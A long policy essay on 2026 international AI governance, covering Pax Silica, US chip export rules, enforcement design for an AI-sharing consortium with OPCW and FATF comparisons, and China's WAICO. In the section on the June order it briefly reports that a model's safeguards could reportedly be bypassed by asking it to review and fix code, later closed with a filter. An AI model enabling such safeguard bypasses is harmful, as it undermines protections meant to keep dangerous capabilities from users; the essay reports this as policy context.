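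At the June summit, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, announced a training school with Stanford University and plans for a joint economic zone in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Bean, a fellow at ORF America, finds few tangible results beyond the school and a customs project in Panama. He reports that critics call the initiative non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but he thinks it is the best vehicle for cooperation on AI supply chains. Washington can make a separate deal with each partner based on that partner's strengths, such as minerals or ports.

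That flexibility and the absence of duties help explain how Pax Silica grew from seven signatories to 25 in eight months. A treaty with inspectors would have taken years. But Bean also warns that the effort will be undercut if partners don't see clear benefits. A declaration with almost no obligations can survive for a while even if it brings members few benefits, but they would lose little by ignoring it.

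The Panama project is small, but it would reward good conduct. The State Department proposes a "Silicon Highway" on which shippers would use cryptography to verify their cargo, and software would compare manifests with customs declarations to assess risk. Qualifying shipments would get through faster, so a company that keeps honest records would save days at the port instead of waiting for an inspector. Bean thinks the tracking data could also help enforce export controls on AI chips. A system like this might be more useful than another declaration for the country whose customs office has never inspected a shipment.

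It may take some time to arrive. The department offered up to $50 million for the project, and applications closed on 20 August. As of mid-November, Bureaucracy Times could not verify that anyone had won the money. It also asked how a company wrongly excluded from the fast lane could correct the error.

The UAE, a recipient country, has offered to accept checks and proposed a platform that would give "verifiable visibility" into where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). It had good reason to volunteer, because it wants a great many chips and, since 2023, American controls on the Middle East have reflected a fear that chips sold there will end up in China. Location and control are easier to demonstrate than authorised use, but the offer suggests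 that some buyers would accept real inspection if it made their supply more secure.

### Two more statements

At the June summit, governments also signed a separate document, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. Newspapers sometimes confuse it with Pax Silica, which led Middle East AI News to report that Pax Silica had 35 members. Not all of the statement's signatories are members of Pax Silica. Estonia, for example, is only an observer (Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026)). A smaller group signed a third text in November.

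| Document | Signatories | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Secure supply chains for AI |
| AI Opportunity statement, June 2026 | 35 countries and regions, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit* (2026) | Light regulation and more private investment |
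| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure |

The June AI Opportunity statement sets expectations for governments that are nearly the opposite of those in a safety bargain. Under Chips for Peace, members would test frontier models and hold back dangerous ones. The statement's signatories "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test, deploy and scale AI. They also hope to expand access to compute and jointly export their AI technology to partner countries. The word "safety" does not appear in the statement, and a government that passed a strict testing law would risk looking less aligned with the group.

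The statement doesn't forbid such a law, and its wording is as loose as the Pax Silica Declaration's. A signatory could test frontier models thoroughly and argue that this helps "trusted" AI spread. But if the United States began treating the statement as a condition of access, countries would have a reason to drop the rules that most consortium proposals call for.

The United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. According to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed on a common way to identify two kinds of asset that need protection. One is sensitive technology whose theft or transfer could give a hostile state a military or economic advantage. The other is infrastructure such as ports, power grids and data networks. They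 also called for stronger enforcement of national policies and proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience.

This is closer to a duty than anything in the original declaration. If ten governments agree on which technologies are sensitive, they can at least notice when one of them sells them freely. The US State Department says the text gives the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it." Bureaucracy Times points out that the declaration leaves its implementation open. The working groups may or may not turn it into inspections and shared export rules.

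### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. DW reported that anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 was mostly for vetted organisations. The company had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from both models, even inside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed the sender. The order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees but not to Americans abroad. Americans lost access too, because Anthropic shut off both models for every customer worldwide. Its older models stayed available.

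The letter gave no specific reasons. As Anthropic understood it, people could get round Fable 5's safeguards essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but thought that applying the standard used here to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying so. The government had presented its evidence only verbally, which made the dispute hard for outsiders to judge.

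Foreign users could do nothing to get their access back, and neither an alliance with the United States nor careful conduct would have protected them from losing it. Britain was a founding signatory of Pax Silica and one of the 18 close allies under the Diffusion Rule, and its own institute had helped test the model, yet British hospitals and banks lost access along with everyone else.

Within days, the G7 leaders were discussing their plan for "trusted partners", without stating what partners would have to do to qualify. Meanwhile, the commerce secretary used the same phrase for the first users to regain access, which were selected organisations in the United States. Pax Silica had already been offering "trusted partners" the full stack for half a year, and no definition of the phrase had been published.

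The second Pax Silica summit opened on 25 June, while the controls were still in force. Ten governments signed up that week for access to the full stack of AI technology, even though their citizens were barred from two of its newest products. They may have expected the order to end soon, or thought that membership would help them the next time controls were imposed.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the technique, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. Access did follow performance in this case, but it was Anthropic's performance, and foreign governments had no part in it. Access to Mythos 5 was restored only for a set of US organisations, so nationality still mattered for the stronger model.

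Politics may also have influenced the original order. DW described it as an escalation in a dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration, whose negotiations over military and intelligence use of the company's models had failed earlier in the year. The security concern may still have been genuine, because the administration was becoming more cautious about frontier models in general. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the president signed an executive order the same month asking all developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review. But if a dispute between a company and its government can interrupt a foreign hospital's service, recipients risk losing access even if they comply with every condition.

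India had particular reason to worry. In January 2025 Washington put it in the middle group and capped its access to chips, then dropped the cap four months later. India became one of the "trusted partners" by joining Pax Silica, a change that a Carnegie Endowment article on India and Pax Silica (2026) calls a "volte-face" in American policy. Four months after India joined, its users lost Fable 5 overnight. None of these changes followed from anything India had done about smuggling or AI safety. The declaration it signed doesn't provide for notice before a cutoff, an explanation or an appeal, so India has no provision to invoke if it happens again.

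### A duty for overseas data centres

In November 2026 the United States introduced a condition based much more on conduct. American controls had stopped Chinese companies from importing the best chips, but a company in Shenzhen could still rent the same chips in another country and use them over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against such remote use on 15 November. The rule took effect four days later.

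Under the rule, advanced chips need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Suppose a data centre in Kenya wants to buy 10,000 new chips and rent 4,000 of them to a software firm in Frankfurt. The firm belongs to a Luxembourg holding company, which is owned by a group in Shenzhen. If 4,000 chips count as significant, the sale needs an American licence. If the operator rents them to a German carmaker instead, this part of the rule doesn't apply. The operator can therefore avoid triggering it by checking who its customers are and choosing them accordingly. Operators can meet this duty, and a data centre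 in a neutral country that checks its customers would do so more easily than one in an allied country that doesn't.

The duty falls on companies, as the security requirements of the Diffusion Rule did. Kenya's government wouldn't have to promise anything, and Washington would avoid slow negotiations with dozens of governments. But Kenya's government would get no credit for helping and have no say in the rule. The operator's honesty is also hard to check from abroad, since a Chinese customer can rent through a shell company just as a smuggler can buy through one.

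The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that the chips will be diverted. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. A Malaysian company with perfect records therefore needs a licence, while an American company with a data centre in Malaysia may not. Malaysia was listed because of its record on smuggling, so the rule partly judges performance, but it also burdens honest local buyers and bases the exemption on a company's nationality.

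Singapore's inclusion is the best evidence that political alignment doesn't guarantee access. Singapore was one of the seven original signatories of Pax Silica, and it signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, the same day the bureau announced that chips for Singapore would need a licence. Membership did not outweigh the American concern about diversion. A Singaporean minister might question the value of membership, but an American official could answer that if allies were exempt, smugglers would soon route all their chips through them.

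The Carnegie Endowment predicted in May 2025 that controls on one set of countries would move smuggling to others, perhaps elsewhere in Asia or in Latin America. Eighteen months later, Washington extended its controls to four countries in South-East Asia and one in South America. Smugglers can move again, and each move requires a new rule. The condition on data centres is more likely to keep up because it applies to anyone who rents out the chips, in any country.

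## What can be done about a member that takes the benefits and shirks the duties?

To penalise a member effectively, a consortium would have to notice the broken promise, get the other members to agree to a penalty, and take away something the member still needed. American officials, by contrast, can refuse a chip licence on their own authority. The consortium's chance of success depends partly on what the member has done.

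### Five kinds of shirking

A member could pay less than it owes, fail to enforce the rules at home, share its access with outsiders, develop forbidden AI in secret, or leave and keep what the others gave it.

| Kind of shirking | Example | How hard it is to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Underpaying | A government sends half of its yearly dues | Easy, because the accounts show it |
| Lax enforcement at home | A customs office never opens a shipment | Moderate: the law looks fine on paper, but a visitor would notice |
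| Passing access to outsiders | A ministry lets a foreign company use its account, or hands over model weights | Hard, especially for weights |
| Secret development | An army laboratory trains a model above the agreed limit | Hard, and harder for smaller projects |
| Leaving with shared assets | A state withdraws and keeps its chips | Easy once it happens, but the preparations may look innocent |

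A provider of hosted access can look for signs that a ministry has shared its account, such as far more traffic than a ministry needs. If a member holds the model's weights, the provider has no such sign to look for, because the member can pass on a copy and keep the original.

Secret development could do the most damage. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, but secretly developed biological weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that defectors, not the convention's own procedures, exposed the programme.

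Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a site just below that size could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in nine and a half months. The work chips can do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, so three years from now the same building, with new chips, could complete the run in about ten weeks.

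A government could probably also obtain the chips for a hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Excluding chips attributed to China, about 3.4 million of the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners, and a hidden site of 10,000 chips would need only 0.3% of those. Knowing a chip's owner doesn't reveal its location, and Epoch AI has identified the sites of just 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large facilities.

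Spies, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers can reveal some of what satellites miss. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates these methods as highly feasible within a year. It also suggests looking for unexplained demand on the power grid, but warns that a military reactor like those on some aircraft carriers might power a large cluster off the grid. If the consortium restricted research as well as training runs, it would have to monitor people as closely as buildings. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to do this and ranks them partly by how much they intrude on privacy.

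Tracking new chips would make the search easier. If members followed every AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, a secret project could use only chips that a state had already hidden when it joined. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would then be necessary only at entry. This timing helps the consortium, because an applicant has the most reason to allow inspections before it has received any benefits.

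The consortium may be able to penalise a member without inspectors finding the hidden laboratory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, or treat it as a sign of a more serious one. In the country of ten million, inspectors were still waiting for visas after two years. Under such a rule, the consortium could penalise the government for not issuing them, without proving what had gone through its ports.

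### When does shirking pay?

A government that weighed only costs and benefits would comply if

*c* < *p* × *q* × *V* × (*d* + *d*² + … + *d*ᵏ)

The left side, *c*, is the one-off saving from shirking. On the right side:

- *p* is the chance that the others detect the breach
- *q* is the chance that they then apply the penalty
- *V* is the yearly value of access over the outside option, such as a free open-weight model
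- *k* is the number of years the suspension lasts
- *d* is the discount factor, which measures how much the government cares about next year compared with this one

With *d* = 0.9, for example, the government treats $10 next year like $9 today.

Suppose the country of ten million can save $3 million by never training its customs officers. The other members have a 40% chance of noticing, and if they do, they will certainly suspend its access for two years. That access is worth $10 million a year more than the best free model. The expected loss is 0.4 × 1 × 10 × (0.9 + 0.81), or $6.84 million. This is more than twice the saving, so the government trains the officers.

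The result changes if free models improve or the other members lose their nerve.

| Situation | Expected loss from a two-year suspension | What the government does | Shortest suspension that would deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $6.84 million | Complies | 1 year |
| *V* falls from 10 to 2 because free models improve | $1.37 million | Shirks | 6 years |
| *q* falls from 1 to 0.3 because members rarely apply the penalty | $2.05 million | Shirks | 4 years |

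Lengthening suspensions may make them less likely, because members that are reluctant to cut off a neighbour for two years will be more reluctant to do it for six. Longer suspensions also do little to influence a government that expects to lose the next election. If *d* is 0.5, the expected loss in the original case is exactly $3 million, which is no longer enough to deter shirking.

Better inspections help most when the access is valuable. If the penalty is certain, the members need only an 18% chance of noticing the breach when *V* is 10, but an 88% chance when *V* is 2. Few inspectors could promise an 88% chance of finding something a government wanted to hide.

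The condition is a simplification. The savings from lax enforcement usually recur every year, so shirking can be more tempting than in the example. But some governments will comply because they believe in the rules or would find it embarrassing to break them. And a government that thinks a secret AI project will protect it from its enemies may value the project far more than anything a consortium could take away.

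### What each remedy can do

The consortium could release access in stages, so that a member never received much more than it had earned. The country might get last year's model when it passed its reporting law and the current one after the inspectors' first visit. The electricity company would get the newest model once the customs office had inspected shipments for a year. This works best with hosted access. If $8 million of a $10 million package is skills and copied weights that nobody can take back, only $2 million a year counts towards *V*, and the government will shirk as soon as it has the skills and weights. Staged access is also slow, particularly for poor countries that need time to build a working customs service.

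Graduated suspension starts with a small loss of access and increases it until the member remedies the breach. A mild penalty can deter more than a harsh one because members are more likely to impose it. They might agree to withhold the newest model from a neighbour but would never vote to close its hospitals' accounts. In the example, the member's expected loss is $3.42 million if detection always leads to a suspension that removes half the value of access, compared with $2.05 million if detection leads to full suspension only 30% of the time.

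Gradual steps work better against a lazy government than a determined one, which could use the time between warnings to finish what it was doing. The draft superintelligence treaty by Scher and colleagues begins its enforcement with diplomacy and economic sanctions. That treaty is aimed at states that secretly work towards superintelligence, and sanctions would be an excessive response to a few unopened boxes.

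A deposit can make up for a low *V*. Each member would give money to a neutral holder when it joined and lose it after a proven breach. If access is worth $2 million a year more to a member than its outside option, a deposit of $4.1 million would be just enough to make it comply. The holder could also use deposits to cover unpaid dues. A poor country may not have $4.1 million to set aside, but the consortium could build up the deposit by holding back part of the country's early benefits. Forfeited deposits should not go to the members that judge the breach, because those members would then profit from finding one.

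Expulsion ends a member's duties along with its benefits, so it is usually the wrong response to lax enforcement. It may be worthwhile if the member passes everything it receives to outsiders, but it does not penalize a state that was planning to leave.

The consortium can prepare for departures by requiring notice. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a notice period of four months for an agreement that caps the size of training runs. Finke reasons that the fastest frontier data centre took about four months to build, so a signatory that gave notice when a state outside the agreement started building one could still withdraw in time to stay ahead. In a consortium that shares access, a departing member's duties would need to continue during the notice period, but deliveries of chips and weights would need to stop so that it could not stockpile them.

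Export controls are slow, but they are the only one of these remedies that still works after a state has left the consortium. If the state is running a secret project, export controls also limit what it can build next, whereas losing a hosted account might hardly affect the project.

### Syria loses its vote

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, has tried both suspension and trade controls on Syria. Syria joined in 2013 and said it had chemical weapons at 26 locations. The OPCW had reason to believe there were another 100, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

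In April 2020, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian aircraft had dropped sarin twice and chlorine once on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Three months later the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to do three things:

- declare the sites where it had made and stored the weapons used in the attacks
- declare any other chemical weapons and production sites it still had
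- resolve the gaps in its original declaration

Syria took none of the required steps. On 21 April 2021, more than four years after the attacks, the member states suspended its rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office (OPCW, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons*, 2021). The rights were to return once the Director-General reported that Syria had taken all the steps. It was the first time the OPCW had suspended a member's rights since its founding in 1997 (Quinn and Masterson, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, 2021).

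The suspension had no visible effect. In November 2023 Syria had still not completed any of the steps, and the member states agreed on a stronger measure. OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2023) recommended that every member block the supply of certain precursor chemicals and dual-use equipment to Syria. This was the first use of the convention's provision on collective measures, according to OPCW (2023).

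The OPCW detected Syria's use of chemical weapons and suspended its voting rights as punishment, but those rights were worth very little to a government that was fighting a civil war with poison gas. An AI consortium that could suspend only voting rights would have as little influence over a state with a secret AI project.

Syria began to cooperate after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new government opened sites and records, and in August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that this was the first time since 2014 that the OPCW had verified the destruction of Syrian chemical munitions (transcript in United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026)).

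By then the OPCW's Council had already restored Syria's rights. It did so by consensus in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances", DW reported. But 19 of the 26 issues raised by OPCW staff were still unresolved, so Syria had not passed the test set in 2021. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* explains that in November 2025 the members had authorised the Council to restore the rights on the basis of progress so far instead. Their decision, OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), states that it sets no precedent.

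Rewarding Syria's government made sense because it was finally letting inspectors in. But the next suspended state will probably cite Syria's case to ask for its own rights back before it has met all its obligations. A consortium could avoid this problem by writing partial restoration into its rules from the beginning, specifying which benefit a member regains at each step.

The OPCW was right to suspend Syria's rights but not its duties, because Syria still had to declare its weapons and admit inspectors. When a willing government took over, the legal basis for inspections was already in place. If the OPCW had been able to expel Syria and had done so, the new government would have had to rejoin first.

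### The grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has had more success with a penalty that looks milder. It publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses in their controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. A country usually goes through these steps, most of which Uganda's financial intelligence agency sets out in Financial Intelligence Authority's *How the FATF lists and de-lists countries* (2025):

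1. Experts from other countries evaluate its laws and how well they work. In the current round, they also give it a list of reforms to make within three years.
2. If it makes too little progress, a regional group drafts an action plan with it.
3. Its government commits to the plan at a high political level, and FATF adds the country to the grey list.
4. The country reports regularly on its progress.
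5. When it has completed the plan, experts visit to check that the reforms will last. FATF's members then decide by consensus whether to take it off the list.

By October 2024 FATF had publicly named 112 countries and territories, and 85 of them had made the necessary reforms and left the process, according to FATF figures in SAMIFIN's *"Black and grey" lists*. Algeria and Côte d'Ivoire joined the grey list that month. FATF removed Algeria in June 2026 (FATF 2026) and Côte d'Ivoire in October.

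The penalty from grey-listing comes from foreign banks, which become more cautious about payments and loans because they worry about trouble with their own regulators. The listing itself doesn't formally restrict any transactions. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimate that bank and capital inflows fall by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, that is $325–650 million less each quarter. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an IMF working paper, also found a large reduction. Several older studies found little or no effect, but Lagarda and Verastegui argue that annual data hid the reduction.

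This arrangement addresses the problem of members that won't punish a neighbour. FATF's members have to agree to list a country, but thousands of banks then act out of self-interest, without another vote. A consortium could similarly publish its findings on how well each country tracked its chips. Chip sellers and cloud companies that risked fines for supplying smugglers would then demand more paperwork from buyers in careless countries, and data-centre owners there would soon complain to their customs minister.

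It would also inherit the grey list's faults. FATF asks banks not to cut off entire classes of customers, according to *International cooperation* (2026) by Finland's financial regulator, Finanssivalvonta, but FATF can't control how far banks go. Lagarda and Verastegui find that the fall in inflows is concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and that countries recover only 40–70% of the loss after leaving the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships. A penalty that continues after the reforms are complete is unfair and gives a government less reason to make them.

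In October 2024 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) changed its listing criteria to focus on its own members, on rich countries and on countries with larger financial sectors. It expected the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries on its lists in the next round (FATF 2024). An AI consortium could start with the same priorities, since a country with a single mid-sized data centre can leak far fewer chips than a major trading port.

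It's less clear how much crime the grey list prevents. Lagarda and Verastegui measure flows of money, not money laundering, and the 85 successes are countries that satisfied FATF's own experts. Some had probably learned mainly how to pass an evaluation. Very isolated states also have little to fear from being listed. Iran is on FATF's separate blacklist, for which FATF urges countermeasures such as limits on bank branches. It has still failed to address most of its action plan since 2016.

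### A member too powerful to expel

All of these penalties are much harder to use against a state the others depend on. If the United States broke the rules of a consortium that shared American models, the other members could hardly punish it by withholding those models. Its *V* would be zero, so better inspections wouldn't help either.

FATF faces a milder version of this problem with Russia. It has suspended Russia's membership, but O'Donoghue reports in *Russia avoids FATF's 'blacklist' despite Ukraine pressure* that in October 2024 it again kept Russia off the blacklist despite heavy pressure from Ukraine. Blacklisting would have called on every member to treat Russia as high-risk.

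A powerful member can also weaken the rules from inside. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use technology, decides by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has single-handedly blocked updates to its control lists. If an AI consortium needed every member's consent to add a new chip to its export controls, any one member could block the addition.

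The other members could threaten to stop following the rules themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers an agreement in which states prove their compliance using features built into AI chips, and retaliate if one of them stops complying. The retaliation would probably include ending their own compliance, which would leave everyone in more danger. Such a threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would hurt the members who made it, and a government will set *q* close to zero if it doubts the threat.

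In the agreement Finke considers, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke also mentions a stronger arrangement from earlier proposals, in which the signatories jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can stop development by withholding them. This arrangement would give smaller members real power over a large one, but Finke assumes it won't be available.

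The other members could still bar a state from voting on its own case, and require inspectors to publish their findings even if the accused government objects. They could also penalise companies instead of governments. Britain and Japan can't suspend the United States, but they could stop their own public services from buying models from an American developer that had hidden a training run. The developer would lose customers, even though its government has no access that the other members could take away. These measures wouldn't stop a great power determined to build something in secret, but they would make careless or commercially motivated violations more expensive.

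### When the provider breaks its promise

Members that keep their promises can lose access too. The June 2026 order cut off British users along with everyone else, and Wasil and colleagues note that inspectors were still confirming Iran's compliance after the United States left the nuclear deal. Such cases weaken the threat of suspension, because a member that may lose access anyway has less reason to comply. Suppose the country of ten million thinks there is a 60% chance that the provider will cut it off anyway. The expected loss from shirking then falls from $6.84 million to $2.74 million, which is less than the $3 million the government saves by shirking.

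A neutral body could decide whether a member has broken the rules before anyone suspends it. At the OPCW, technical staff establish the facts and member states choose the penalty. A consortium could go further and have independent arbitrators rule on the alleged breach. The provider and the accused member might each choose one arbitrator, and those two would choose a third from an uninvolved country.

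Accuracy matters as much as independence. If the consortium suspended 40% of shirkers but also 25% of compliant members, shirking would raise a member's risk of suspension by only 15 percentage points. The expected cost of shirking in the example would then be $2.57 million, again too little to deter it.

Arbitrators may not convince everyone. In September 2026 Russia told the Security Council that the OPCW's staff had spent more than ten years politicising the Syrian case, even though investigators had published detailed findings. The provider may also ignore a ruling, since arbitrators in Geneva don't control servers in Virginia. They could more easily award money. If the provider had to place a deposit in escrow, as Justen suggests, the arbitrators could pay it to a member that lost access without good reason. Washington would be more likely to accept this than a foreign veto over its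 security decisions, and the member could put the money towards another system.

A notice period would protect members even when nobody had broken the rules. Finke's four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements, and it is meant for states that leave a treaty. A hospital might need longer to move its records and retrain its staff on another model. But a provider sometimes has a good reason to suspend access at once, for instance if it discovers that anyone can use a model to attack power stations. The consortium could allow an emergency suspension of, say, ten days that would end automatically unless the arbitrators extended it. Under that rule, the US government would have had to explain the June order to arbitrators outside the government before the 18 days were up.

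Shared hosting would make members less dependent on any one government. Suppose data centres in three countries ran the same model, each could serve every member, and suspending a member required the agreement of at least two of the three host governments. If each government independently had a 10% chance of wanting to cut off an innocent member in a given year, the chance of a wrongful suspension that year would be 2.8%.

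The hosts might not be independent in practice. American law could reach a data centre in the Netherlands if an American company ran it or the chips were subject to American export controls, so the consortium would need operators, and ideally supply contracts, that no single government could control. Extra sites also create more opportunities for theft. If thieves had a 1% chance each year of stealing the weights from any one site, three sites would raise the total risk to almost 3% a year. That risk is probably worth taking for more reliable access to a model that helps tax offices process forms, but a stolen copy of a model that can find holes in a power grid's software could do more harm than several wrongful suspensions.

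## Which states would accept the bargain?

Arbitrators and shared hosting would make access more dependable, but the government that controls the models would have to agree to them, and it would be giving up a freedom it uses. Most other governments would mainly be promising not to do things they can't do anyway, such as training enormous models, although they would also have to pay for inspectors and customs officers. The same agreement can therefore look like a bad deal to the United States and a good one to Kenya.

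### The United States

A consortium would need the United States to supply most of what it shared. The best reason for the United States to agree is that it can't make frontier AI alone. It relies on Taiwanese chip factories, Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory, and an allied government that gets access to the models on good terms has more reason to keep refusing sales to China.

Sharing frontier access might also discourage other states from building rival models. According to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), Europe and Canada are making concerted efforts to depend less on American technology companies. If they could count on access to American models, they would find it harder to justify spending billions to build their own.

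Shared rules would also look more legitimate than rules written in Washington. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

The United States has reasons to refuse that are at least as strong. An ally that received weights or training methods could leak them or become a competitor. Inspectors would have to visit American laboratories too, and a limit on training would affect American companies first, because they are the closest to reaching it. If a foreign panel ruled against a model that the armed forces wanted, the president might have to delay it.

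The United States also already has much of what a consortium would give it. Licences let it choose who buys advanced chips, and countries have joined Pax Silica without a firm promise of access. To accept limits on its own conduct, the United States would need something extra from a consortium, such as reliable enforcement of export controls by other countries.

### What the company heads asked for

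The companies that would supply the models want a coalition led by the United States. On 17 June 2026, the last day of the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for one at a private lunch with the leaders. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that the countries should cooperate on trade in chips and critical components and on structured access to frontier models, meaning use on terms the provider controls. He wanted to exclude China, and he asked for joint work on the risks of AI in cyberattacks and bioterrorism. This account comes from a source who spoke to CNBC, and PYMNTS notes that reports of the lunch gave few details.

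Sam Altman put more weight on a forum where nations could cooperate and get impartial analysis of what AI systems can do. He wanted it to set "globally accepted standards" for testing. A coalition without China would have trouble getting its standards accepted globally.

The executives linked access to common rules in general terms. The public information doesn't show whether a country that ignored the rules would lose access, or who would decide. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, reportedly agreed that the United States could take a leading role in setting standards, but declined to comment publicly.

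All three companies would gain customers from a coalition that guaranteed foreign access. Anthropic had a more immediate interest, since the American order of 12 June was still keeping its two newest models offline. The order also made the executives' proposal harder to sell to European officials, who were already worried about an American "kill switch", because the coalition would be led by the government that had just used one.

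The US government has objected less to supplying American AI than to the rules that might come with it. At a UN dialogue on AI in July, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Washington would probably welcome a coalition that exported American models and required little testing. It would be less willing to join Chips for Peace, because it would have to regulate its own developers.

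A second objection would likely come from the officials behind the June order, who would not want a treaty that obliged them to keep foreign accounts open while arbitrators considered the evidence. Allowing emergency suspensions of ten days might satisfy some of them.

### China's gains and sacrifices

China could gain a great deal from joining a consortium. It could buy chips that American export controls now deny it, and would learn more about what American laboratories were building. In return, it would have to stop buying smuggled chips and let foreigners inspect data centres that may also serve its army. China and the United States would each be suspicious of the other's inspectors.

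In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, the Chinese government called for respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI and for countries to develop AI as a global public good under the UN, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The public-good principle fits shared access well, but any government could cite the sovereignty principle as a reason to turn inspectors away.

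Amodei's coalition would exclude China, so China might never have to choose. It has started an organisation of its own instead.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. He warned of an AI "monopoly" and offered training, research partnerships and open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more followed within weeks, and the total had reached 38 by 9 November, according to 曹 and 孙's (2026) Xinhua report, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

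Most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Vietnam. Serbia, Belarus and Georgia joined from Europe. According to India's World, no Western or strongly Western-aligned country was among the founders. India didn't join either, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has gone through the founding agreement. It limits WAICO to civilian AI and gives it several jobs:

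- matching members that need AI products or services with members that can supply them
- helping countries train people and build capacity
- coordinating technical standards, governance rules and development strategies
- encouraging joint scientific work and open-source AI

Members therefore get help using AI, but no guaranteed account on a frontier model and no quota of chips. The most concrete offer so far comes from China, whose president, Xi Jinping, promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). If the 37 members other than China shared every place equally, each would get about 27 a year. That would be useful to a small ministry, but it wouldn't train enough engineers to run a national data centre.

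The duties are lighter still. Any state can apply, and the agreement sets no entry criteria. Members pay annual dues on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, and the organisation may take account of their ability to pay. A state must give at least a year's notice before leaving. Magliveras describes no inspections, safety laws or export controls, so paying dues is almost the only duty a member could fail to meet.

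The members are supposed to decide by consensus. If they can't, a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of those present and voting, and two-thirds of all members must attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend and 18 votes could be enough. China would therefore have no formal veto over an organisation that was based in its largest city and depended largely on its technology.

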